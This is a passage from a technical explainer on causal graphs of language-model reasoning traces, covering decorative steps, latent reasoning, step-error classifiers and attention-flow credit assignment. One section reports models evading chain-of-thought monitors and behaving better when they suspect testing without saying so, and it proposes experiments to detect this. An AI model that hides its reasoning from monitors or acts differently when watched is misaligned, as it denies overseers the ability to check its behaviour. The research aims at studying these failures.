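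"Ideal" is an odd word given the addition results. GPT-4 could evidently add the numbers by itself and ignored the nonsense it was given, while DeepSeek-R1 followed it and got most of the sums wrong. DeepSeek-R1's steps do influence its answer, which is good for anyone who wants to understand the model by reading them, but a user who wants the correct sum would prefer GPT-4's behaviour.

A bigger problem is that the hint tests whether the model follows a suggestion, not whether it uses the direct route. In the pens problem, adding "I think the answer is 9" leaves the boxes, the pens and the sale unchanged. A model could ignore the hint, use its steps, and also take the number of boxes directly from the question, and the paper would class this as a causal chain. To test the dashed arrow, the experimenter has to change the number of boxes.

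Replacing the thinking text with random content lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. But the steps stayed in place during this test and presumably repeat the main results of the thinking, so the test measured only the thinking's direct effect. The table may likewise understate the effect of the steps, because the thinking text stayed in place when the steps were randomized. On multiplication, the 65.2% may come from problems where the model found the product in its thinking text. Randomizing both texts together would show how much the answer depends on written reasoning of either kind.

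Finally, the sizes of the effects are more useful than the labels, because the labels depend on a significance threshold. On FOLIO, random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 7.1%, and the paper draws no arrow. On addition, the hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 1.8%, and the paper draws an arrow.

### Decorative steps

Some steps in a trace may matter while others don't. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao et al., 2025) calls a step decorative if it looks like reasoning but has very little effect on the answer. In a graph, such a step has arrows coming in but no path to the answer.

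Their True Thinking Score disturbs a step twice, once with the preceding text intact and once with that text disturbed as well. It then averages the two effects on the model's confidence in its answer:

```
score  =  ½ × ( effect with context intact  +  effect with context disturbed )
```

The second measurement helps detect steps that repeat information. Suppose the trace states twice that there are 12 pens. Disturbing the second statement lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 if the first is intact, but from 0.80 to 0.10 if the first is also disturbed. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.70) = 0.36, whereas a single test with the first statement intact would have given 0.02.

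On the AIME mathematics problems, an average of only 2.3% of steps scored 0.7 or more in a Qwen2.5 model. The other 97.7% aren't necessarily decorative. Each effect is at most 1, so a step with no effect in the intact text can't score above 0.5, even if it would be enough to produce the answer by itself. A step that has no effect because another part of the trace backs it up therefore always falls below the 0.7 threshold.

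Zhao and colleagues also found that passages where a model checks its own work can be decorative. This is plausible, but a genuine check of a correct calculation changes nothing, so it scores as low as an empty one. The experimenter can tell them apart by planting an error. If the trace says "12 − 5 = 8. Let me check that", a genuine check should produce the 7. Zhao and colleagues instead looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls whether the model uses a step. Steering along it could make the model reason through a step it would otherwise have ignored, which sometimes changed the result.

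### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models don't write their intermediate steps at all. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input:

```
written chain    top hidden state  →  draw one token  →  embedding  →  next pass
latent chain     top hidden state  ─────────────────────────────────→  next pass
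```

This removes the bottleneck at the sampled token, so long serial calculations no longer have to appear in the text.

Latent steps also change which experiments are possible. The experimenter can't run the first pens test, because there is no written "12" to keep while the question changes. Resampling a latent step gives the same vector every time, because the model draws no token there. Swapping vectors still works, and it is easier when the model always takes the same number of latent steps, because the steps for "3 boxes" and "2 boxes" then line up automatically, which written traces often don't.

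Li et al. (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, treated the latent steps of Coconut and a similar system, CODI, as nodes and intervened on them one by one. Influence often skipped steps instead of passing only from each step to the next, and different steps seemed to have different functions. If so, it would be misleading to describe latent reasoning as a written chain without the words.

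Other tests give reason to doubt that the latent steps do much reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's latent tokens had little effect on its answers, while disturbing written chains had a much larger effect. Coconut also relied on shortcuts in the datasets, so its good scores weren't evidence of reasoning. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) examined models that generate latent tokens in place of mental images. Large changes to the input barely altered these tokens, and large changes to the tokens barely altered the answer. This suggests that the input mostly influenced the answer without passing through the latent tokens.

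A latent step could still matter in a way that noise doesn't reveal, because random changes may mostly affect parts of the vector that the model never uses. Copying in the vector from a related problem is a stricter test, because the experimenter knows which answer to expect if the model uses the copied vector.

### Reasoning that the newest models leave out

Coconut and similar models are research systems, but the largest commercial models also seem to be doing more of their reasoning without words. A few weeks after Anthropic introduced its latest models on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at reaching solutions without writing out the reasoning. He gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on methods that inspect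 a model's activations directly.

This finding is about ability, like the 77.8% that Qwen2.5-7B reached without steps. It shows that Mythos 5.2 could bypass the written reasoning on harder problems than its predecessors could. When it does write steps, it may still use them, as Qwen2.5-7B appeared to.

OpenAI instead measures monitorability, which is how well a reader of the model's text, usually another model, can detect properties of its behaviour, such as an attempt to sabotage a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability separately under ordinary and adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

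OpenAI says the evidence that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the researchers told it to. They found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and they think evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the architecture, since a model can only leave out as much serial reasoning as it can do between tokens. However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

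These results don't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1's answers depend more on its written steps. Written steps can strongly influence an answer and still leave out what a monitor needs to know. In the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, for example, the professor's hint affected the answer through the written steps, although they never mentioned it.

### What a graph could add

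A drop in monitorability doesn't show where the missing influence went, but a graph could. Suppose a model behaves better when it suspects that it is being tested. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that this kind of awareness occurs at significant rates and that the model doesn't always verbalize it. An experimenter could remove the signs of a test from the prompt and compare two cases:

| What happens to the reasoning text | If the action changes |
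|---|---|
| The experimenter keeps it fixed | The suspicion has a route around the words |
| The model writes it again | The suspicion has some route, through the words or around them |

If the action changes only in the second case, the influence probably passes through the text, and better monitors might be able to detect it. If the action changes just as much in the first case, we can't expect a monitor that reads only the text to detect the influence.

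To capture influence that bypasses the written words, the graph needs nodes inside the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which could suggest some of these nodes by translating hidden states in the middle layers into concepts. It builds on an earlier lens that measured how small changes in a hidden state affect later computation, averaged over many token positions. Some positions gave very noisy measurements, so the new version sorts the states into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier lens. They present it as a preliminary result.

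Like a probe, such a lens only identifies candidate nodes. If it shows "12" at the colon of a pens trace that never mentions 12, the experimenter still has to replace that state with the one for "8" and check whether the answer changes from 7 to 3.

### What a missing arrow can't prove

A missing arrow from the question to the answer, or from a suspicion to an action, is only limited reassurance, because it means only that a particular change made no measurable difference. If the experimenter removes the signs of a test and the action stays the same in all 100 rollouts, the true rate of change could still be about 3%, since the chance of seeing no changes at that rate is 0.97 to the power of 100, or roughly 0.05. Over a million such requests, that rate would change about 30,000 actions.

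A graph also can't contain causes that the experiment didn't vary. If every prompt looks like a test, the model's suspicion that it is being tested is constant, so the graph can't have an arrow from that suspicion, however much it matters. Changing the number of boxes wouldn't reveal it either.

Missing arrows from the steps are just as hard to interpret. A step may seem to have no effect because another step repeats it, or because the model corrected the edit. Even if the steps have no effect on the pens problem, they may matter on a problem too long for the model to solve between two tokens.

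## What finished graphs have been used for

Researchers have used graphs to detect reasoning errors and to choose which tokens to reinforce in training. Others have specified a graph in advance and made the model follow it. A graph can be useful even if some of its arrows are wrong. Error detection, for example, only requires that graphs look different when the reasoning goes wrong.

### Finding wrong steps

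Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a classifier can recognize a wrong step from its attribution graph. (They aren't the Zhao and colleagues who studied decorative steps.) They call their method CRV and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. Replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, and build an attribution graph for each step that the model writes.
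2. Prune the graph to the parts that carry about 80% of the influence on the output.
3. Summarize the graph in a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how influential they are and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K. A program checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged each step, and the researchers reviewed a substantial subset by hand.

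The table shows how often each method would rate a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Test steps | Best simpler method | CRV, trained on same task | CRV, trained on best other task | CRV, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 69.6% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 57.0% | 70.6% |

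CRV beat all ten simpler methods on every task. It had an advantage over most of them because it uses labelled steps, while they need only the model's output probabilities or the way its hidden states change between layers. Two were classifiers trained on the average hidden state of a step, and they scored only 54% on arithmetic.

CRV would still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it flags 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong, so in 10,000 Boolean steps it would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues also think the method takes too much compute for practical verification, and they present it as a tool for studying errors.

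They conclude from the weak transfer between tasks that each task has its own error pattern. The classifier may also have learned something simpler, such as which kinds of step tend to go wrong in a given task. Comparing correct and incorrect steps of the same kind and length would help separate these explanations.

The graph's connections themselves seem to contribute little to the arithmetic result. Leaving out the numbers that describe them lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, still 14 points above the best simpler method. Leaving out the activity and influence of individual features lowered it more, to 88.3%. But the influence scores depend on the connections, so this test doesn't show that a plain list of active features would work as well.

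Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to correct an error in the model's solution of 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important inputs pointed to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

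This is good evidence that the multiplication feature contributed to the mistake. But a last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next token, so suppressing it may stop the model from writing the wrong operation without showing what led the model to that operation. Explaining that would require tracing the graph further back.

### Why a model misuses retrieved text

A language model can give a wrong answer even when a retrieval system has supplied the right passage. Guo and colleagues compared attribution graphs for correct and incorrect answers to questions that require combining several passages. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and examined 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

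The graphs differed in the same ways on all three datasets:

| Measure | Correct answers, compared with incorrect |
|---|---|
| Longest path | Longer |
| Average number of arrows per node | Higher |
| Share of possible arrows present | Higher |
| Groups of three nodes with no arrows between them | Fewer |
| Groups in which two nodes point to a third | More |
| Highest PageRank of any node | Lower |

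A node's PageRank score is high when other high-scoring nodes link to it. A lower maximum score means that no single hub dominates the graph.

Guo and colleagues interpret these differences as deeper and better-organized processing, but several of them could follow simply from a difference in the number of arrows. In a random graph with 20 nodes and 40 arrows, about 49% of all groups of three nodes have no arrows between them. With 60 arrows, that falls to about 32%. The graph with more arrows will usually have longer paths too, even though both are random. To show that the organization matters, the researchers would need to compare each real graph with random ones that have the same numbers of nodes and arrows.

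The fifth measure is also confusing because the paper defines it as information from two nodes merging in a third, but later interprets a high value as the opposite, one node distributing information to several others.

Correct answers relied more on layers 8 to 18, where the model typically combines information from different tokens, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers. Guo and colleagues also mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. In many failures, the model used text that superficially matched the question, and the question's influence faded as the retrieved text became dominant. In successful cases, the question continued to influence how the model used the evidence.

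Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and one passage gives the filming location. A model that only matches the film's title may answer with that location. To avoid this, it has to keep using the words "director" and "born" while it reads the passages.

Other work has found a similar loss of earlier information in long reasoning traces. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues) combined attention and gradients into maps of influence between steps. In one kind of failure, early layers focused too much on the current step and barely used earlier text. These maps are simpler than attribution graphs, so it may be possible to detect the broad problem without tracing individual features.

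It is harder to tell whether the graph patterns cause the wrong answers, because difficult questions could produce both sparser graphs and more errors. A stricter comparison would be between correct and incorrect answers sampled for the same question. Guo and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, which gives only one answer per question.

They also built an error detector from the graph measures. In addition, they strengthened the question's influence inside the model, which corrected some wrong answers. This supports their diagnosis that the model uses the question too little. But strengthening the question's influence might help on many tasks, so the improvement doesn't confirm the particular paths in the graphs.

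### Deciding which tokens to reinforce

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a long solution and receives a reward only at the end, based on whether the answer was right. GRPO, a common method, has the model write several solutions to each problem, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Every token in a solution receives the same credit, whether it was the decisive number or a filler word.

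Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, give more credit to tokens that lie on strong paths from the question to the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, treats attention weights as arrows, averaged over heads and over the middle third of the layers. It then calculates three quantities:

```
reach(i)     =  sum over later tokens k of    W(i, k) × reach(k)
share(i, k)  =  W(i, k) × reach(k) / reach(i)
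flow(k)      =  sum over earlier tokens i of  flow(i) × share(i, k)
```

W(i, k) is the attention from token k to the earlier token i. Reach measures how much of a token's influence gets to the answer, and the answer's own reach is 1. The flow starts in equal parts at the tokens of the question, and each token passes on everything it receives.

For example, suppose that a pens trace contains the word "Hmm", which the answer ignores, and that the answer gives half of its attention to the "12". The flow from the "3" in the question then divides as follows:

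```
            attention to "3"      reach        product     share
"12"              0.6         ×    0.5     =     0.30        75%
"Hmm"             0.8         ×    0       =     0            0%
answer            0.1         ×    1       =     0.10        25%
```

"Hmm" attends most strongly to the "3", but it receives none of the flow because no path leads from "Hmm" to the answer. Without this correction, most of the influence would go to "Hmm" and never reach the answer.

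FlowTracer selects the 40% of tokens with the most flow and multiplies their training updates by 1.5. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The attention baseline also selects tokens for extra credit, but by their highest attention scores instead of by paths.

| Model and maximum length | GRPO | Attention baseline | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1K tokens | 37.1% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
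| Qwen3-4B, 8K tokens | 44.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1K tokens | 39.4% | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K tokens | 50.3% | 50.9% | 52.5% |

FlowTracer's average scores were 2 to 4 points higher than GRPO's and 1 to 2 points higher than the attention baseline's. Giving extra credit to random tokens had almost no effect on the averages, so larger updates alone don't explain the gain. The calculation needs one more forward pass per solution and added 2–5% to training time.

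However, the advantage depends on the proportion of tokens selected. With the 8B model and short solutions, selecting 20% or 60% of the tokens instead of 40% gave averages of 40.1% and 40.2%, below the attention baseline's 41.3%. Dong and colleagues chose the proportion empirically, so part of the margin over the simpler method may come from tuning.

Much of the gain also comes from punctuation and line breaks. With the 4B model and short solutions, rewarding only high-flow punctuation and line breaks gave 38.8%, rewarding only high-flow tokens with more meaning gave 37.6%, and the full method gave 39.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that punctuation can store a summary of the preceding phrase. It also suggests an even simpler baseline that rewards punctuation without calculating flow.

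FlowTracer doesn't measure its arrows by intervention. Dong and colleagues did test the selected tokens, by masking 20% of the tokens in GSM8K solutions and having the model regenerate the text:

| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

High-flow tokens therefore tend to matter, but the test doesn't show whether a particular arrow leads from one token to another. Using the exact flow values as training weights lowered the 4B model's average to 28.7%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO. A few tokens hold most of the flow, so extreme weights could have caused this drop even if the flow values were accurate. Dong and colleagues recommend using flow only to rank tokens, and don't claim that attention fully explains the model's reasoning.

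### Making the model follow a graph

A researcher can avoid some of the uncertainty about arrows by controlling what the model sees. For the pens problem, the experimenter could ask two questions in separate contexts:

```
How many pens are in 3 boxes of 4?                 →   12
A shop has 12 pens and sells 5. How many are left?  →   7
```

The second context doesn't contain the boxes, so the model can't use them to bypass the 12. The model answers each sub-question using only its parents in the graph, so the boxes can't influence the answer through the dashed arrow from the original question.

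The restriction also removes useful information. If the original problem said that the shop only sells full boxes, and the second sub-question omitted this, the model couldn't detect the omission. It also couldn't check its answer against the original problem. If the first answer is wrong, the second will probably be wrong too, whereas a model with access to the full context might correct the error.

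Breaking questions into parts doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Anthropic reports in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that answering through sub-questions made the written reasoning more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought while keeping good task performance. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) progressively restricts which earlier parts each step may depend on. Comparing accuracy before and after each restriction could show which missing connection reduces accuracy most.

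*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead has the model express its reasoning as a graph that a program can execute. The program's result can then differ from the answer that the model writes. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems:

| Method | Program's result correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 5.2% | 56.5% |
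| Fine-tuning on graphs | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| Graph-based reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 67.6% |

With only examples in the prompt, the model solved more than half of the problems, but its graphs almost never gave a correct solution, so most of its correct answers can't have come from the graphs. Training eliminated this difference, and reinforcement learning also made the model's answers more accurate.

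On ProofWriter's logic problems, the same model's graphs were much better from the start. With only examples in the prompt, the graphs gave the right result in 82.8% of cases, and the model answered correctly in 92.4%. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98.9% and 97.8%.

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model's answer comes from the graph, because both could be right on the same easy problems for different reasons. A more direct test would be to change one value in the graph and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

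### Does success show that the graph is accurate?

A classifier can succeed with a wrong graph. If wrong steps tend to be longer, and longer steps produce more nodes, the number of nodes will help to predict errors even when the arrows are random. Each of the four uses therefore needs its own test of the arrows:

| Use | What its success supports | A test of the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong steps | The graph contains information about errors | Shuffle the arrows between the same nodes and retrain the classifier |
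| Diagnosing retrieval failures | The question has too little influence in many failures | Block one path that the graph marks as strong, and a matched weak one |
| Assigning credit in training | High-flow tokens are good targets for larger updates | Replace attention with arrows measured by masking, and compare the training gains |
| Imposing a graph | The model can work with restricted information | Change a parent's answer and see whether the child's answer follows |

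For the first three uses, the published successes are mainly evidence of a useful predictor. The corrected multiplication shows more than that, but it confirms only the role of one feature, not the structure of the graph around it.

Separate contexts give a stronger guarantee, because a model answering a sub-question can't use text outside its context. The guarantee applies only to arrows missing from the graph. A model that receives the 12 may still ignore it, and within each context it can reach its answer by any route.
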